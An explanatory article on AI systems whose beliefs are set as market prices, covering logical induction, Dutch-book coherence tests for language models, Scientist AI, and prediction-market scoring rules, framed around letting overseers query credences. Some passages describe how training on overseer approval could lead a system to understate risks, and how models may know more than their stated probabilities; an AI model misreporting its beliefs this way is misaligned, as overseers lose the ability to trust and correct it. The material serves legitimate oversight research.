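# AI systems whose beliefs are market prices: what can be read from them, at what cost, and whether the system acts on it

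## What it would mean to read an AI system's beliefs as prices

In a prediction market, people trade contracts on uncertain events. A contract might pay $1 if a named candidate wins an election and nothing otherwise. If it trades at 60 cents, observers usually read the price as a probability of about 60 per cent. A few related AI designs have been proposed that run such a market inside a single machine. Simple programs called traders buy and sell contracts on sentences, which are statements in a formal language or in English that can be true or false. The price of a contract serves as the system's degree of belief in that sentence.

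The idea of organising a mind as a market has a long history in AI research. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) traces it back to John Holland's "bucket brigade", in which simple rules bid for the right to post messages on a shared board. The design with the most developed theory is logical induction. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that prices every sentence of a formal mathematical language and revises the prices day by day. The paper calls the algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical. Related designs that are practical use machine-learning models, or agents built on language models, as the traders.

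### A weaker guarantee than alignment

An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its designers and users intend, but nobody knows how to write that intention down in full. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) argues that a foolproof specification of unacceptable behaviour could require spelling out exponentially many cases. Price-based designs are meant to guarantee something smaller. An overseer, meaning whoever is responsible for checking the system, should be able to ask for its credence (its degree of belief, from 0 to 1) in any sentence and get the credence that the system uses. Such a request is called a query.

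Being able to read a system's credences doesn't limit what the system is trying to achieve, but it helps an overseer judge the system's plans. Suppose an AI system that manages an electricity grid produces a maintenance schedule too complicated for any engineer to check. The overseer asks for the system's credence in the sentence "If this schedule goes ahead, a hospital will lose power this month". If the answer is 0.3, the overseer can reject the schedule without following the reasoning behind it, even if nobody thought to mention hospitals during training.

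A system's beliefs can sometimes be inferred from its behaviour if its goal is known. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt that gives conditions for doing this. For example, an agent might have to choose between two treatments, where a hidden variable decides which one works. An experimenter varies the probability of that variable and records the point at which the agent switches treatments. If the experimenter knows how much the agent values each outcome, they can infer from the switching point what the agent believes about the treatments' effects. When the goal is also unknown, the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and beliefs, and more observation can't distinguish them without further assumptions. Reading the credences directly would supply the beliefs, but not the goal.

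The property breaks up into five requirements, and a system can meet some of them while failing the rest.

Coverage is the requirement that the overseer's sentence has a meaningful price. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) represents the system's beliefs on a given day as a finite list of sentences with their prices, and any sentence missing from the list gets a price of 0 by default. An overseer who asked about the hospital and received such a 0 would take it for a confident denial, even though no trader had considered the matter.

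The prices must also be coherent, meaning that they agree with one another under the laws of probability and logic. If the system prices "a hospital will lose power" at 0.3 and "every hospital will keep power" at 0.95, the overseer's decision depends on which wording the overseer happened to think of.

Here, a price is accurate if it matches what the system knows. A grid controller with poor weather data may therefore give a price that is wrong about the world but still accurate in this sense. The worrying case is a controller whose scheduling component has in effect worked out that the hospital will lose power, while the price of the English sentence saying so stays at 0.02. Researchers call the general problem "eliciting latent knowledge".

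Robustness concerns how training affects the prices. If developers reward the system for schedules that overseers approve, and overseers reject schedules with a high price on outages, training favours low prices. The system can reach them by planning schedules that are less prone to outages, or by pricing the risk of outages too low.

The last requirement is fidelity of action, which means that the policy, the mechanism that selects what the system does, has to act on the displayed credences. A controller could run an excellent internal market but choose its schedules with a separate neural network that doesn't use the market's prices.

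Herrmann and Levinstein propose a similar list for language models in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). On their account, a pattern inside a model counts as a belief to the degree that it is accurate, coherent, uniform across subject matters, and used by the model. They expect many patterns in a network to be approximately coherent, so coherence alone isn't enough to identify a belief. Researchers have to search for the beliefs because nobody designed the network to keep them in a particular place. A market design fixes that place in advance, so no search is needed, but the system may still know things that its prices don't reflect.

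### Shares, prices and Dutch books

The link between belief and betting goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who used it around 1930 to justify the laws of probability. A share in a sentence is a contract that pays 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in the sentence treats 0.7 as the fair price of a share, the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell.

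Prices set carelessly can be exploited. Suppose a system prices "it will rain in Montreal tomorrow" at 0.7 and the negation of that sentence at 0.5. A trader sells the system one share of each and collects 1.2. Exactly one of the two sentences is true, so the trader pays out 1 and keeps 0.2 whether or not it rains. If the two prices added up to less than 1, the trader would buy both shares instead. A set of bets that guarantees one side a profit whatever happens is called a Dutch book. De Finetti proved that a finite collection of prices admits no Dutch book if and only if the prices are coherent, meaning that they agree with some probability distribution.

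Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turn the theorem into a measuring instrument. Write $p_i$ for the price of sentence $i$, and $b_i$ for the number of shares a trader buys in it, negative if the trader sells. Let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if sentence $i$ is true in outcome $j$ and 0 if it is false. The incoherence of the prices is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee per share traded:

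$$\ell(p)=\max_{\sum_i |b_i|\le 1}\ \min_j\ \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i)$$

The inner minimum picks the worst outcome for the trader, and the outer maximum picks the trader's best portfolio. In the rain example, the trader makes 0.2 on two shares, or 0.1 per share, so the incoherence is 0.1. Andrews and Sarkar show that the incoherence always equals the distance to the nearest coherent prices, where distance is the largest change to any single price. In this example, the nearest coherent prices are 0.6 and 0.4, each 0.1 away from the price the system quoted.

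An overseer can compute the measure without knowing whether it rained. This is useful because the questions an overseer most wants to ask are often ones whose answers nobody can check yet. But a forecaster with absurd beliefs can easily pass the test. Someone who is certain that every share on the stock market will rise by exactly 150 per cent tomorrow is perfectly coherent. The measured incoherence also never falls as the tester adds sentences, and it may rise, so a system that shows none on twenty sentences may still show some when a twenty-first is added.

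### Uncertainty about logic

Probability theory handles uncertainty about rain well, but much of an AI system's uncertainty is of another kind. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the difference with an observer who knows a computer's program but is unsure what it will output. If the input depends on a coin toss the observer did not see, the uncertainty is empirical, and only looking at the coin will remove it. Suppose instead that the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, and the observer has not done the calculation. This uncertainty is logical, because the observer already has all the information needed and could settle the question by thinking.

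Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about the result of a calculation. One of its laws holds that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let B be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7". If B is true, it is a theorem of arithmetic, and every statement implies a theorem, including "1 + 1 = 2". A reasoner who obeys the law must therefore be at least as sure of B as of 1 + 1 = 2. If B is false, its negation is a theorem, and B must get probability 0. Someone who has not done the calculation would sensibly give B a probability of about 0.1, but the theory rules this out in both cases. Garrabrant and colleagues note that I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950.

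The betting argument has the same problem. Suppose the system prices the sentence about the digit at 0.1, and a trader computes the digit and finds that it is a 7. The trader buys at 0.1 and collects 1 without any risk. The philosopher Ellery Eells observed that a reasoner fails de Finetti's standard if the bookmaker knows even one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. Only a reasoner who knows every logical consequence of everything is safe. Logical induction keeps the betting argument but weakens the bookmaker, requiring only that no trader with limited computing time and bounded risk can make unlimited profits.

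Most practical queries mix the two kinds of uncertainty. Whether the hospital loses power depends on next week's storms and on what the schedule implies for a network whose layout is already in the system's files. Further computation can therefore move the price without any new information from outside. The system's credence is always its credence after a certain amount of computation, so an overseer who queries too early may get a price that accurately reflects the system's current credence but that the system would soon revise.

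### Credences without a market

Anyone can already ask a language model for a probability, so coverage, in the thin sense of getting some number for any English sentence, takes almost no effort. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), a study of language models playing Twenty Questions, uses the two usual methods. For models that answer at once, it takes the probabilities that the network assigns to "Yes" and "No" as its next word; models that reason first are asked to write the two probabilities. Commercial services have started to sell such numbers directly. *System1-Arena* (2026) compares ten models built to return a probability for each possible answer to a question, including OpenAI's Decisions API, and its main component contains 78,362 questions.

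Andrews and Sarkar tested the coherence of 15 models' probabilities by asking each model how likely a stock's next-day return was to fall in various ranges, with each of 14 related questions in a separate session. They measured incoherence as the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the answers. It ranged from about 0.2 cents per dollar staked for the open model GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, although the models' accuracy hardly differed. For GPT-OSS-120B, an irrelevant remark in the prompt could multiply the incoherence about tenfold. Putting all 14 questions in one prompt nearly eliminated it. This suggests that the model produces its numbers afresh for each prompt and can reconcile them when they appear together. An overseer who sends one query at a time gets numbers that haven't been reconciled.

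The evidence on fidelity is more encouraging. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate session, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability contained everything the model knew about the diagnosis, the decision would add no information about it. The decisions did add some, so the models knew more than they stated, but the difference was small for the strongest models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 16 differently worded questions and decisions about each of 500 cases in three areas: kidney disease screening, the party game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. For the most capable models, a single number inferred for each case ranked held-out answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons,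 and the stated probabilities were fairly good measurements of that number. These results describe how current models behave on yes-or-no unknowns, and nothing in the models' design guarantees them. Yamin and colleagues warn that fine-tuning could teach a model to state distorted probabilities.

Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, is an attempt to train a system specifically to answer probability queries. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, in which a neural network called the Predictor estimates the probability that a natural-language statement is true, given a body of data. Preprocessing rewrites most of that data from "X" to "this person claimed X", so that a query about X should return an estimate of whether X is true rather than an imitation of what people say. Training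 uses a fixed dataset and no feedback from the consequences of predictions, which removes the direct reward for answers that steer events or please an overseer. Ordinary program code then withholds any output whose risk of harm the Predictor estimates to be too high, so for these vetoes, at least, the system acts on the probability it reports.

The paper's main theorem bounds the probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor by the product of two factors: the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those with similar training loss, and how far training can inflate that share. The paper proves the bound but only argues that both factors are small. It gives requirements for the preprocessing but no algorithm, and it concedes that the Predictor could hold knowledge in a form that no statement expresses. The accuracy guarantees hold only as data and computation grow without limit,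 a weakness that logical induction shares.

LawZero, the Montreal non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025 to build the system, is still developing it. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components. In September, Canada and Germany committed 300 million Canadian dollars to the next phase, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail that estimates the risk that another AI system's action would cause harm and blocks the action if that risk is too high.

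## How logical induction sets its prices

Logical induction gets its probabilities from a simulated market, whereas Scientist AI gets them from a trained neural network. Garrabrant and colleagues specified every step of the market as an algorithm. On each simulated day, a source of proofs may release new theorems, the traders submit their trading plans, and the algorithm sets prices in response to those plans.

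### Theorems come in, orders go out

The market's information comes from the deductive process, a program that releases a finite set of sentences each day and never withdraws any. $D_n$ is the set of all sentences released by day $n$. In the standard example, $D_n$ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most $n$ characters. The aim is for a provable sentence to trade near 1 long before the process releases it.

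The algorithm has no access to what the sentences mean. It treats each one as built from basic sentences using "and", "or" and "not", and numbers would be enough to identify the basic sentences. On a given day, it might receive the information that "#92305 or #19666 is true, and #8517 is false". Some traders will happen to contain useful arithmetic, because the market eventually admits every efficient program, but the algorithm has no information about which ones.

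A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy for each day. The strategy is a formula that turns prices, including those of the same day, into orders, so "buy more the further the price falls below 0.8" is a typical one. Write $T_n[\phi]$ for the number of shares of sentence $\phi$ that the trader buys on day $n$, negative if it sells, and $P_n(\phi)$ for the price. If $W(\phi)$ is 1 when $\phi$ is true and 0 when it is false, the trader's gain from that day's orders is

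$$W(T_n)=\sum_\phi T_n[\phi]\,\bigl(W(\phi)-P_n(\phi)\bigr).$$

A trader can contribute to the market and make money by correcting a single kind of inconsistency, without any opinion on whether a sentence is true. One example trader in the paper compares the price of $\phi$ with the price of "not not $\phi$", then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one in a quantity equal to the gap. At prices of 0.40 and 0.46, it trades 0.06 shares each way and makes 0.0036 whether or not $\phi$ is true. Garrabrant and colleagues count this among the main differences from standard methods of pooling expert predictions, which require every expert to forecast the outcome.

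Traders face two restrictions. The time a trader takes to produce its strategy for day $n$ may grow only as a polynomial in $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^{10}$. The strategy must also be a formula that uses only prices, fractions, addition, multiplication, maximums and $1/\max(1,x)$, a form of division whose denominator is never less than 1. These operations are all continuous, so a tiny change in a price produces only a tiny change in the trader's order. The method for setting prices depends on this continuity.

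### What counts as beating the market

Most shares in such a market have not paid out yet, and some never will, so defining winning requires a way to value unsettled holdings. Garrabrant and colleagues value them using worlds, each of which labels every sentence true or false. A world is plausible on day $n$ if it respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" and labels every sentence in $D_n$ true.

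This condition is weak, since it requires only truth tables. There is a plausible world in which the 87,653rd digit of pi is both a 7 and an 8 until the deductive process releases a theorem that rules it out. The set of plausible worlds shrinks as theorems accumulate.

A trader's holdings have one value in each plausible world. The trader exploits the market if the set of all these values, over all days,

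$$\Bigl\{\,W\Bigl(\sum_{i\le n}T_i\Bigr)\;:\;n\ge 1,\ W\text{ plausible on day }n\Bigr\},$$

is bounded below but not above. In other words, there is a fixed limit to how far behind the trader could ever have been, but no limit to how far ahead it could get.

Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.5 every day, a trader buys one share a day, and the proof arrives on day 100. On day 99 there is still a plausible world in which the sentence is false and the trader is down 49.50. From day 100 no such world remains, and the trader is ahead by 0.50 for every share it has bought. It keeps buying, so its gains grow without limit and it exploits the market.

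A trader can exploit the market even if none of its shares ever pays out. Suppose the axioms prove "$\phi$ or $\psi$" but neither prove nor disprove $\phi$ or $\psi$ individually. A trader buys 10 shares of $\phi$ at 0.20 and 10 of $\psi$ at 0.30, for 5 in total. Once the deductive process releases "$\phi$ or $\psi$", at least one set of shares is worth 10 in every plausible world. The trader is then ahead by at least 5 and can repeat the purchase indefinitely if the prices don't change.

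A sequence of prices satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits them. A sequence that satisfies the criterion is a logical inductor.

A reasoner fails de Finetti's standard if it can be made to take a single sure loss. The logical induction criterion allows any finite loss, so a trader that computes a digit of pi before the market does may keep its profit, provided it can't go on profiting forever. As a result, someone could set all of a logical inductor's prices to 0 on the 23rd day and the sequence would still satisfy the criterion, because a trader can make only a finite profit from one bad day. The criterion therefore gives no guarantee about the price an overseer reads on a particular date.

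*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) measures a language model's incoherence by the largest guaranteed profit from betting against it, as Andrews and Sarkar do, but adds versions that, like logical induction, restrict which traders may bet. It also counts a model as incoherent if its credence in one statement changes with the question format or the language. Its traders need a sure profit from one portfolio, whereas the logical induction criterion concerns profits that build up over unlimited time as proofs arrive.

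### Merging all the traders into one

The algorithm must set prices that none of infinitely many traders can exploit. It does this by merging them into a single trader and choosing prices that this merged trader cannot exploit.

Simply adding up everyone's orders would not work, because a reckless trader with unlimited losses could cancel out the profits of a successful one, and the merged trader would then fail to show that the market was losing money. A procedure called Budgeter prevents this. It takes a trader and a budget $b$, and cancels all further orders if the trader's holdings could have lost $b$ or more in some world that was plausible on an earlier day. Otherwise it multiplies the day's orders by

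$$\min_{W\text{ plausible}}\ \frac{1}{\max\left(1,\ \dfrac{\text{today's loss in }W}{b+\text{net gain so far in }W}\right)}.$$

For example, a trader with a budget of 1 might already be down 0.60 in its worst plausible world, leaving 0.40. If it orders two shares at 0.50 and they are worthless in that world, it would lose another 1.00. That is 2.5 times what remains, so Budgeter multiplies the order by 0.4. The trader gets 0.8 of a share and risks 0.40. If the trader's possible losses always stay below the budget $b$, Budgeter leaves its orders unchanged. Any trader that exploits the market has some limit on its losses, so a large enough budget never restricts it.

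TradingFirm does the merging. It needs a list of all efficient traders, but no general test can tell whether a program always finishes in polynomial time. The list therefore pairs every program with every polynomial time limit, and an overrun counts as an order for nothing. Trader number $k$ joins on day $k$. Since nobody knows in advance how large a budget a trader will need, TradingFirm includes a copy of it for every whole-number budget. If $B_n^{k,b}$ is the day-$n$ strategy of trader $k$ with budget $b$, the merged strategy is

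$$F_n=\sum_{k\le n}\ \sum_{b\ge 1}2^{-k-b}\,B_n^{k,b}.$$

A computer can work out the sum over budgets even though it has infinitely many terms. On any given day, Budgeter never intervenes when the budget is large enough, so all copies with budgets that large place identical orders.

The weights ensure that the merged trader can never lose more than 2 in total. A copy with budget $b$ can lose at most $b$, and adding up $b\cdot 2^{-k-b}$ over all traders and budgets gives 2. If one copy's winnings grow without limit, so do the merged trader's, because they are at least $2^{-k-b}$ times that copy's winnings, minus 2. So if any efficient trader exploits the prices, the merged trader does too.

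The last procedure, MarketMaker, receives the formula $F_n$ before any prices for day $n$ exist. It looks for prices at which the merged trader gains at most $2^{-n}$ that day in every world. The series $\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\dots$ adds up to 1, so the merged trader can never be ahead by more than 1. The merged trader therefore doesn't exploit the prices, and so no efficient trader does. This means the algorithm produces a logical inductor, provided MarketMaker can always find such prices.

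By the same inequalities, trader $k$ with budget $b$ can be ahead by at most $3\cdot 2^{k+b}$. With a budget of 1, this limit is 6,144 for the tenth trader on the list and about $7.6\times10^{30}$ for the hundredth. The criterion requires only that these limits be finite. But if only a trader far down the list detects a pattern, the guarantee allows the market to misprice that pattern for an extremely long time.

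MarketMaker needs no mathematical knowledge, because its limit applies in every world, including impossible ones. In this algorithm, the deductive process affects prices only through Budgeter. Once a sentence has a proof, buying it can't lose money in any plausible world, so Budgeter no longer restricts solvent traders that buy it. Traders that keep selling it below 1 lose money in every plausible world and use up their budgets. The buyers' demand then pushes the price towards 1.

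### Finding prices nobody can profit from

MarketMaker faces a circular problem, since the orders depend on the prices and the prices have to suit the orders. Garrabrant and colleagues solve it with a price-adjustment map. Let $p$ be a list of candidate prices and $F_n[\phi](p)$ the merged trader's demand for $\phi$ at those prices. The map sends each price to

$$\mathrm{fix}(p)(\phi)=\mathrm{clip}\bigl(p(\phi)+F_n[\phi](p)\bigr),$$

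where clip replaces anything below 0 by 0 and anything above 1 by 1. Adding a number of shares to a price makes no economic sense, but it gives the right answer at a fixed point, meaning a list of prices that the map leaves unchanged.

The map raises the price of any sentence the merged trader buys, unless that price is already 1, and lowers the price of any sentence it sells, unless that price is already 0. Prices don't change at a fixed point, so there the merged trader buys only at 1, sells only at 0, and doesn't trade any other sentence. None of these trades can make a profit, whatever is true.

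With a single sentence, the map sends a price of 0 to something at or above 0, and a price of 1 to something at or below 1. If the map is continuous, it must leave some price from 0 to 1 unchanged, and that price is a fixed point. With many sentences, the demand for one can depend on the prices of others, so all the prices have to be right at once. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem covers this case because it states that every continuous map from a cube to itself, in any finite number of dimensions, has at least one fixed point. The cube here has one dimension for each sentence that the merged trader might trade that day, and the algorithm gives every other sentence a price of 0.

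A single discontinuous trader can make the argument fail. Suppose a trader buys one share when the price is below 0.5 and sells one when it is 0.5 or more. The map sends every price below 0.5 to 1 and every other price to 0, so no price maps to itself. Whatever price MarketMaker posts, there is a world in which this trader gains at least 0.5 that day, which is more than the permitted $2^{-n}$ on every day after the first. If the order instead changes continuously from buying one share at 0.49 to selling one at 0.51, demand passes through zero at 0.5, and MarketMaker can post that price. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret continuity as a limit on how precisely traders can see prices. Continuity also ensures that a stable price exists for a sentence that refers to its own price.

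MarketMaker has to search for its prices because Brouwer's theorem proves that a fixed point exists without locating it, and the point's coordinates may be irrational. It tries lists of rational prices one by one, checks each against every combination of truth values for the traded sentences, and stops at the first list that keeps the merged trader's gain to at most $2^{-n}$ in every case. By continuity, some list close to the fixed point will pass, so the search always ends, although it may take an impractically long time.

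A small case shows how the pieces fit. Suppose only two traders are active and they trade one sentence at price $p$. Trader A's demand is $3(0.8-p)$, so it buys below 0.8 and sells above. Trader B's demand is $1(0.3-p)$. Setting the total to zero gives

$$3(0.8-p)+(0.3-p)=2.7-4p=0,\qquad p=0.675.$$

At that price A buys 0.375 shares and B sells 0.375, so their orders cancel and the market maker is left holding nothing.

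| Trader | Shares | Gain if the sentence is proved | Gain if it is refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.375 | +0.122 | −0.253 |
| B | −0.375 | −0.122 | +0.253 |

If the sentence is proved, A receives 1 for each share it bought at 0.675, a gain of 0.325 per share. If it is refuted, A loses what it paid and B keeps it.

The price is an average of 0.8 and 0.3 in which A counts three times as much as B because its orders respond more strongly to the price. On the first day these weights have nothing to do with accuracy, but accuracy affects them later through the budgets. If A keeps losing on similar sentences until Budgeter cuts its orders to a third of their size, the two traders have equal weight and the next price is 0.55.

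The example also shows why MarketMaker searches for a fixed point: repeatedly adjusting prices may never settle on one. At a starting price of 0.5, demand is 0.7. Adding the two gives 1.2, which clip reduces to 1. At 1, demand is −1.3, so the price falls to 0. At 0, demand is 2.7, so the price returns to 1. It then alternates between 0 and 1 forever and never reaches the fixed point at 0.675.

### Learning ahead of proof

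The criterion mentions only profits, yet it forces the prices to learn. If an efficient program could recognise a pattern among provable sentences and the prices kept ignoring it, some trader would run that program and profit without end. Garrabrant and colleagues turn this reasoning into a series of theorems, of which provability induction is the most basic. Let $\phi_1,\phi_2,\phi_3,\dots$ be a sequence of theorems such that a program can write down $\phi_n$ in time polynomial in $n$. Then

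$$\lim_{n\to\infty}P_n(\phi_n)=1.$$

If every sentence in the sequence is disprovable instead, the limit is 0.

The formula concerns the price of the $n$th sentence on the $n$th day, however long the sentence's proof is. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms can't prove this for all inputs at once. The claim can be proved for any particular input by running the program. Suppose also that the deductive process needs until day $2^n$ to finish the run on input $n$. If the market has learned the pattern by day 20, it prices the claim about input 20 near 1 that day, more than a million days before the proof arrives. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

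If the theorem were false, the price of $\phi_n$ on day $n$ could fall below 0.95 infinitely often. A trader could then buy one share on such a day, wait for the proof, make a profit of at least 0.05, and start again. Because it holds at most one unproved share at a time, its risk is bounded, but its profits grow without limit. The criterion rules this out, and the same argument works for any threshold below 1. The theorem doesn't limit how long the learning takes, so "day 20" in the example assumes that the market has already learned the pattern.

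For many sequences, no efficient program can tell the true sentences from the false ones. One example is the sequence "digit number $A(n)$ of pi is a 7", where $A(n)$ grows so fast that nobody could compute the digit by day $n$. The paper calls a sequence of provable or disprovable sentences pseudorandom with frequency $p$ if the fraction of true sentences tends to $p$ in every infinite part of the sequence that an efficient, continuous formula can pick out, even with the help of the market's prices. For any such sequence that a program can write down efficiently, the price $P_n(\phi_n)$ tends to $p$.

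If the digits of pi are as unpredictable as they look, the market keeps the price of each of these sentences at about 0.1 until the digit is computed, then moves it to 0 or 1. Traders could profit by betting against any other persistent price. If the price stayed at 0.07, for instance, a trader could buy regularly and gain 0.03 per share on average. But if some efficient program could predict the digits, a trader could use it, and the prices would have to follow its predictions.

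An overseer who judges such a market by its track record can be wrong about it. Garrabrant and colleagues describe sentences that come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where all the sentences in a group are true if one remote digit of pi is even and false if it is odd. A price of 0.5 is right for each sentence. But once a group of a million comes out true, at least 90 per cent of the sentences priced at 0.5 so far have been true, and the market looks badly biased. A later, larger group can make it look biased the other way. They prove that the average gap between price and truth keeps returning arbitrarily close to zero, and that if the gap settles at any value, that value is zero.

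### Whether every logical inductor is a market

A system designed entirely differently from the algorithm might also satisfy the criterion. There is a short argument that any such system's credences could have come from a market, in which case every logical inductor can be described as a market.

Any sequence of prices that satisfies the criterion also clears a particular market. This market contains all the efficient traders, each with a finite budget, and one more trader, M, whose orders are the exact opposite of everyone else's combined. Total demand at those prices is therefore zero.

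So far the trick would reproduce any prices, however foolish. Requiring M to have a finite budget too excludes the foolish ones. M loses whatever the other traders win. If one of them exploits the prices, M's losses grow without limit and it eventually goes broke. If none of them does, each trader's winnings are bounded and M can keep covering them. With infinitely many traders, their winnings must also add up to a finite total. Capping their combined budget doesn't ensure this, since a budget limits losses and not gains. But the total can be made finite by choosing the stakes after the fact, with smaller ones for the traders that win most.

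The argument describes the prices but gives much less information about the system that produces them. M is constructed from the trades it has to offset, and it need not be an efficient program. It also cancels the other traders' orders at whatever price is posted, as long as its budget allows, so the market would clear at the given prices but also at many others. If the original system were a neural network, M could contain everything that made the network's credences good. An overseer could call those credences prices and still find no traders in the network to inspect. The overseer also could not confirm that the argument applies, because no finite record of prices can show whether a system satisfies the criterion.

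The traders in the 2016 algorithm are separate programs, so in principle someone could list every order behind a price. The list would include weighted orders from many budgeted copies of every trader admitted so far, and the algorithm solves for all the prices together. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge in their 2017 paper that the way their logical inductor updates its beliefs is not very transparent. A query returns a credence without a readable explanation of its value.

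## Ensembles of predictors that trade with each other

The logical induction algorithm is far too slow to use because it has to search for prices. Related practical systems simplify the problem by using a small, fixed group of trained models as the traders and pricing only questions whose answers somebody will later observe, such as whether a company's profits will exceed a target. The observed answer settles the market by determining what each share pays, and therefore which traders gain money.

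### A market maker that follows a formula

Several of these systems set prices with the logarithmic market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson designed. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) presents it as a cross between scoring rules, which reward an individual for stating good probabilities, and betting markets, which produce a consensus from a group. Hanson's *Combinatorial Information Market Design* explains that the rule acts as a market maker when trading is heavy and as a simple scoring rule when trading is light.

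Unlike the market maker in logical induction, this one doesn't need to see anyone's trading plan in advance. Let $q_Y$ and $q_N$ be the numbers of Yes and No shares sold so far, and let $b$ be a positive number that the designer chooses. The rule uses a cost function $C$ and a price $p_Y$ for Yes:

$$C=b\ln\!\left(e^{q_Y/b}+e^{q_N/b}\right),\qquad p_Y=\frac{e^{q_Y/b}}{e^{q_Y/b}+e^{q_N/b}}.$$

A trader pays the amount its purchase adds to $C$. The price rises as the trader buys, so later shares in the same order cost more than earlier ones. Doubling $b$ doubles the number of shares needed to change the price by a given amount.

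Suppose $b$ is 100 and the price of Yes is 0.25. A trader with a credence of 0.5 buys 110 Yes shares for about 41, an average of 0.37 each, which raises the price to 0.5. The trader gains 69 if the answer is Yes and loses the 41 if it is No. In general, a trader that moves the price from $p$ to $p'$ gains $b\ln(p'/p)$ if the answer is Yes and $b\ln\frac{1-p'}{1-p}$ if it is No. The expected gain is highest when $p'$ equals the trader's own credence, so a trader that cares only about the current trade should move the price to its credence.

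When the gains from successive trades are added together, the intermediate prices cancel out, so the traders' combined gain depends only on the first price, the last price and the answer. If a yes-or-no market opens at 0.5, the market maker can lose at most $b\ln 2$, or about 69 when $b$ is 100, however many trades take place.

The logarithmic rule also suits bets on one event given another. Hanson found that only the logarithmic version doesn't change the probability of the given event, so the price of "storm" stays the same after a bet on "outage, given a storm".

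### Wealth as a record of accuracy

If every trader moves the price to its own credence and ignores what the others did, the final price is the last trader's credence. Letting all the traders bet at once with their own money instead gives more influence to those with good records.

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, worked out what happens when every trader follows the Kelly rule, a betting strategy that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth and hence its long-run growth. Let trader $i$ hold a fraction $w_i$ of all the money and have credence $p_i$, and let $p$ be the price. If $p_i$ is above $p$, the trader spends a fraction $(p_i-p)/(1-p)$ of its wealth on Yes shares. If $p_i$ is below $p$, it spends $(p-p_i)/p$ of its wealth on No shares. Counting No shares as negative, its order in both cases is

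$$\frac{w_i\,(p_i-p)}{p\,(1-p)}.$$

Buyers and sellers balance when these orders add up to zero. Since the fractions $w_i$ add up to 1, this happens at

$$p=\sum_i w_i\,p_i,$$

which is the average of the traders' credences, weighted by wealth. Settlement then multiplies each trader's wealth by $p_i/p$ if the answer is Yes, or by $(1-p_i)/(1-p)$ if it is No. Bayes' rule would make the same adjustment to the probability that trader $i$ is the right one to believe.

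For example, suppose traders A and B each start with half the money. Every day, A's credence in rain is 0.8 and B's is 0.3.

| Day | A's wealth | B's wealth | Price of rain | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.550 | Rain |
| 2 | 0.727 | 0.273 | 0.664 | Dry |
| 3 | 0.432 | 0.568 | 0.516 | |

On the first day, A stakes 56 per cent of its money on rain and B stakes 45 per cent against. It rains, so A's wealth becomes 0.5 × 0.8/0.55 = 0.727. The second day is dry, and A's wealth becomes 0.727 × 0.2/0.336 = 0.432. Bayes' rule gives the same figure. A assigned probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 to a rainy day followed by a dry one, B assigned 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and 0.16 is 43.2 per cent of their sum.

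The price changed each day although neither trader's credence did. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 such traders, each with a fixed credence chosen at random, and the price closely followed the observed frequency of the event. When the event had occurred in 10 of the first 15 rounds, traders with credences near two thirds were the richest.

They also proved a guarantee that holds even if an adversary picks the outcomes. Penalise each forecast by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to what happened. If $L$ is the market's total loss and $L_i$ is trader $i$'s, then

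$$L\le L_i+\ln\frac{1}{w_i},$$

where $w_i$ is the trader's starting wealth. The proof takes one line: the trader's final wealth is $w_i e^{L-L_i}$, which can't exceed all the money in the market. With 100 equally rich traders, the market's total loss is never more than 4.6 above that of the best trader, even after a million questions.

A Kelly market is also easier to inspect than a logical inductor. On the second day, A contributes 0.582 of the 0.664 price and B contributes 0.082, so an overseer can see whose opinion the price reflects. If the traders are neural networks, the reasons for each opinion are still hidden.

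### Markets as a machine-learning method

*An Introduction to Artificial Prediction Markets for Classification* (Barbu and Lay, 2011) uses a simulated market to train classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories. Each participant starts with the same budget and has a betting function, a formula for how much of the budget to spend on each category at any given price. For each training example, the program finds prices that will keep the participants' total budget the same whichever category is correct, then settles the bets.

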